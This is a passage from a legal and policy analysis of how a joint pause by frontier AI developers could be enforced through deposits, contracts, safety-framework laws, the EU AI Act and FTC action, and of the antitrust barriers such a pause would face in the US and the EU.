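The agreement could reduce the gain from cheating as well as increase the penalty, for example by making a company delete a model it was caught training during a pause. If deletion removed three quarters of the gain, the expected gain from cheating would fall from $2 billion to $1.4 billion, and a deposit of $3.5 billion would be enough. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, imposed this kind of penalty in 2021, when it made the photo app company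 Everalbum delete facial recognition models that it had built from users' photos without proper consent.

Deposits this large are expensive even for companies that never lose them. If the money earns 4% a year in escrow but the company could earn 12% by investing it in its business, a $5 billion deposit costs $400 million a year. A smaller developer might be unable to join. The agreement also needs to specify who receives a forfeited deposit. If rivals share it, they have a reason to make false accusations, so giving it to a fund for safety research would probably be better.

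Deposits stop working when the potential gain from cheating is too large. Under the formula, a company that believed it could gain $500 billion by being first to automate AI research would need to deposit $1.25 trillion at the same detection rate. Deposits therefore suit a pause of a few weeks, when a company that cheats can gain only a modest lead. They are much less useful for a long pause in a race that each company thinks it could win outright.

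### Suing for breach of contract

Companies that don't want to hand over money in advance could instead sign a contract and sue anyone who breaks it. The company suing would have to prove how much it lost because the other kept working during the pause, which could take years and depend on guesses about what each company would otherwise have sold. The public bears much of the danger but would usually have no right to sue, because it is not a party to the contract.

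The contract could fix the damages in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss. The $5 billion figure is calculated from the cheat's gain and its chance of getting caught, not from anyone else's loss. The drafters would have a better case if, for example, each of four rivals could reasonably expect to lose $1.25 billion. English courts have been more flexible since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, which allows a fixed sum if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it.

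An order to stop a breach would usually be more useful than damages. The parties could appoint an arbitrator with the power to issue one within days, and a court could then enforce it. But courts generally won't enforce an agreement that violates competition law. If a joint pause turned out to be illegal, every signatory could ignore it and ask for its deposit back.

### State laws on safety frameworks

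A developer can change its safety framework more easily than a contract, as Anthropic did in February 2026. However, some laws now penalise a developer that breaks its framework before changing it.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

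A developer could therefore write a conditional pause into its framework, and California could penalise it for ignoring the trigger. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to make this promise. It also lets a developer make a major change to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer that saw the trigger approaching could remove the clause.

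New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, which was the closest either law came to ordering a developer to hold back a model. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on the frameworks that individual developers publish.

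### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice sets out the details about frameworks, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, give it to the EU AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has refused to sign. The code is stronger than the American laws because it includes a duty to hold back a model. But each company applies that duty to its own models, so one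 company's dangerous model would not oblige the others to stop.

None of these laws compels a joint pause, and in most cases their penalties would be too small to deter a company from ignoring one. The table shows this for the earlier example, in which a company gains $2 billion by cheating.

| Penalty | Most the company could lose | Expected loss at a 40% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $400,000 |
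| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| EU AI Act, for a company with revenue of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $600 million |
| Escrow in the invented clause | $2 billion | $800 million |
| Deposit from the formula | $5 billion | $2 billion |

The EU's maximum fine would be enough only for a company with revenue of at least $167 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has well over that, but most AI developers have far less.

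### False promises and the FTC

A company that publicly promises to pause and then secretly carries on may also be deceiving its customers. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and impose large penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order on privacy.

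According to the blog post *Incumbent Advantage*, the FTC had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for weeks when it disclosed the investigation on 30 September 2026. The post says that the investigation concerns how the companies disclose incidents and contain their agents, and that the FTC plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR. This would make it an investigation into safety practices and honesty rather than collusion. It could still make developers more careful about what they promise, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

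### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints and have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable. Under the *rule of reason*, a court examines an agreement's purpose and effects, and weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. Some agreements are so likely to be harmful that courts treat them as illegal *per se*, without considering the companies' justification.

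Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into the per se category. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a joint pause looks like an output restriction because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. An oil cartel limits supply in much the same way. The developers' motive is very different, but a court applying the per se rule would not consider it.

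In 1990, the Supreme Court held a boycott illegal per se even though it accepted that the cause might be worthwhile. Lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees, arguing that low pay was depriving defendants of proper representation. The AI developers would have a stronger case than the lawyers, who were demanding more money for themselves.

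Courts sometimes judge an agreement between competitors under the rule of reason instead of treating it as automatically illegal. They may do so when they have little experience of that kind of arrangement, or when a product could not exist unless competitors agreed on some limits. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), discusses these exceptions. In a 1984 case about college football on television, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams have to agree on rules before they can play at all, but it still ruled against the colleges. AI developers could argue that no court has ever considered a safety pause. It would be harder for them to claim that their products can't exist without one, because they are already selling those products.

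A commitment's wording could affect which rule a court applies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, contrasts an agreement to slow capability development with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it omits the commitment to slow development that would stop the race between companies.

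### How the risk grows with commitment

Felstead applies this analysis to the four versions of coordinated pausing described earlier. Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement and each company decides for itself. A company that pauses because it saw a rival do so is still deciding for itself. Pauses required by law don't violate antitrust law, since a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with anyone.

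A pausing agreement between the developers is the version most vulnerable to an antitrust challenge, and a court might well treat it as illegal per se. The mutual auditor version is easier to defend because each company signs only with the auditor, and objective tests leave the companies less room to decide among themselves when to restrict supply. But if one company's failed test obliges its competitors to stop, the separate contracts work much like a single agreement. Felstead thinks the auditor's independence would support an argument for the rule of reason, though that argument might not succeed.

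The invented clause combines both risky features, because the signatories make a joint promise and then follow a shared certifier. It also creates legal risk from the day a developer signs, before any alarm sounds and before the developer gives up any sales. In criminal cases about price-fixing and similar conduct, the agreement itself is the offence, even if the companies never carry it out. Customers, however, would have trouble claiming damages until a pause had caused them a loss.

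The difference between a safe promise and a risky one can be small. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it, with the details to be worked out "in case-by-case agreements". OpenAI could probably stop competing by its own decision. But Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, which could turn one company's decision into an agreement between two.

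### The features that make a pause work

A pause is more likely to hold if each company has made a firm commitment, must notify the others of a failed test, lets outsiders verify that it has stopped, and pays a penalty if it hasn't. Felstead notes that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and exactly what its terms were. A $5 billion deposit would be particularly good evidence.

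It is probably legal for a government institute to publish a warning and for each company to decide separately how to respond. The earlier game gives an idea of what developers lose by relying on such an alarm without an agreement. In the game, developers without a binding promise obeyed an alarm only if at least 75% of such alarms were right, compared with 40% if they had bound themselves. If antitrust law ruled out an agreement, developers would therefore need a much more accurate alarm. They would also have to trust each other to stop without being able to discuss it much.

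The companies might try to get around this by each adding the same pause clause to its own safety framework. If they did so independently, there would be no agreement. But a court could infer an agreement if identical clauses appeared in the same week, after meetings between the companies.

Even an open offer carries some legal risk. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers. Valassis's chief executive had described, on a call with investors, the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only competitor. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, which it can challenge even if the competitor never accepts. Anthropic's statement that it expected to pause if other developers verifiably did so has a similar form. Its purpose is very different, and the FTC is not known to have objected to it, but the resemblance helps explain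 why companies prefer vague statements about pacing to precise offers.

### Can safety justify the agreement?

If a court applied the rule of reason, the developers would still have to show that the pause had legally recognised benefits. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price for projects, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was beneficial, and judges could not accept a defence that competition itself was dangerous.

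This reasoning is a problem for a joint pause, because developers want one on the grounds that competition makes AI more dangerous. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have never bought the product. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that only a failed test can trigger. The engineers' ban was permanent and covered all their work, whereas a pause could last a few weeks and cover only the most capable models. These differences might not be enough, because the Court rejected the type of argument and not just the breadth of the ban.

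The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) presents the views of a panel of antitrust experts. One thought the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against harm to competition, and feared that if safety could justify an anticompetitive agreement, companies would soon offer many other social goals as excuses. Others believed the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation on safety. Both views may be right, since most cooperation on safety involves testing and sharing information and doesn't restrict output.

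Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their damages. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that a pause made a year's subscription 5% less valuable. The damages would be $240 million, tripled to $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever position the federal agencies take. Felstead argues that the prospect of years in court would discourage developers even if they had a good chance of winning.

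### The lawsuit over the September statements

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September. They claim that the four companies agreed six days earlier to slow down, when the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described the pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

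That is very close to the reasoning in the engineers' case, but the plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks weak. Amodei's essay set no maximum pace and no date. Anthropic released two new models within three weeks of it, which would be unusual for a company that had just agreed with competitors to restrict output. American law also generally protects competitors that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition, and both the July statement and Amodei's essay called for government action.

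The case was still at an early stage at the start of December. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had tried to split off the claims against it and take them to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, a judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does not show whether the companies broke the law. But if loose statements of support can lead to a lawsuit within a week, companies have good reason to expect one over a signed agreement.

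### Do developers need permission?

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and wanted the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Huamani, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

Altman is right about most of what the companies have done. They can admit outside evaluators, improve their monitoring and hold back their own models without anyone's permission. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E also thinks there is more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But Altman's answer doesn't cover a promise to stop when a rival's model fails a test, which would require the companies either to have legal protection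 or to accept an unusually high risk of lawsuits.

Current and former officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this "moat-digging" because he suspects the companies of wanting both regulation and an exemption to keep competitors out. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the former antitrust officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter argued that existing law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. His argument is much less reassuring for companies that want to stop releasing products on the same day than for those that want to share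 information about a security flaw.

### Guidance from the agencies

The Department of Justice and the FTC could explain how they would treat a safety pause. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety coordination as early as 2024. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They have since opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and Felstead reports that several respondents have asked them to protect cooperation between AI developers on safety.

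Restoring the old text would not do much for a joint pause. It included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies presumed to be lawful, such as those whose members had no more than 20% of the market. A research collaboration could also qualify if at least three independent research efforts were competing with it. A pause that included every frontier developer would fail both tests. The zones also never gave anyone immunity, as the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, notes in its submission to the inquiry.

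The developers could instead submit a draft agreement to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the agreement. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Reviews can take months, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. Developers should have time to request a review because they would write a conditional commitment before its trigger is met.

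A favourable letter would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or a later administration. Courts might find it persuasive. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred such guidance to an exemption, partly because agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law.

### An exemption or a legal duty

Congress could go further. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the antitrust agencies of a project can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to specific safety triggers, through a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review. A pause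 with a published trigger, an outside certifier and a clear exit condition would fit this description well, unlike an informal understanding between chief executives.

The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would let AI developers exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". It follows a 2015 law that exempts companies from competition law when they share information about cyberattacks. The bill would make it safer for developers to warn each other and compare test results. It probably wouldn't protect an agreement to stop work, because stopping is hard to describe as information or assistance, so companies that paused together might still be liable.

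The Defense Production Act of 1950 may offer a way around the antitrust problem. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under those agreements. The government used it during the pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. A president who believed that AI threatened national security could try the same approach, but President Trump has rejected calls to slow down.

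Felstead considers a statutory duty the cleanest solution. If the law required every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other, and it could set penalties large enough to satisfy the deposit formula. Amodei's principles for legislation are broadly consistent with this approach. A state could impose the duty too, because federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to conduct that a state clearly requires and actively supervises. The difficulty is political, and Felstead saw no sign in June 2026 that Congress was about to act.

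### Could a pause become a cover for collusion?

Critics fear that companies would use an antitrust exemption to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for one "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that slowing down would benefit established companies like Anthropic at the expense of newcomers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few powerful companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

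The historical record supports these critics. One of the Chamber's experts points to many industries that have set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Developers discussing a pause would also need to exchange sensitive information, such as when their next models will be ready. They could also use it to avoid launching at the same time or to keep prices high.

Several safeguards that make a pause credible would also limit this abuse. Companies could send their schedules to the certifier instead of to each other. The agreement could forbid any discussion of prices or customers, allow any developer to join on equal terms, and end automatically unless an independent body renewed it. A government official could attend the meetings. These safeguards would not satisfy a critic who thinks the companies have invented the danger, but they would make the agreement much less useful to companies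 that had done so.

### European competition law

American permission would not be enough for companies that sell their models in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint pause could do several of these at once. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for a breach, compared with up to 3% under the AI Act.

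The Commission has applied this ban to agreements about technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that would have reduced harm, AI developers would be holding back one that might cause it. But the case shows that companies can break European law by agreeing to slow technical progress, even if they never discuss prices.

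European competition law can also apply to arrangements looser than a signed contract. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports a senior Commission official's view that it is enough to show "concerted practices or information exchange", without a formal agreement. The official was discussing pricing software, but the same rule would apply to developers that privately shared their plans and then all paused.

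Article 101 allows an exception if the companies show that their agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and does not eliminate competition. A short pause with a clear trigger may meet the first three conditions, since a safer model is arguably a better product. The fourth is harder to meet if every frontier developer joins, although they could still compete with the models they had already released. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to rely on this exception. They would have to judge whether their pause qualified, and the Commission or a court could later disagree. As of the start of December 2026, there seems to have been no European decision on an AI pause to guide them, although they could ask the Commission for informal guidance.
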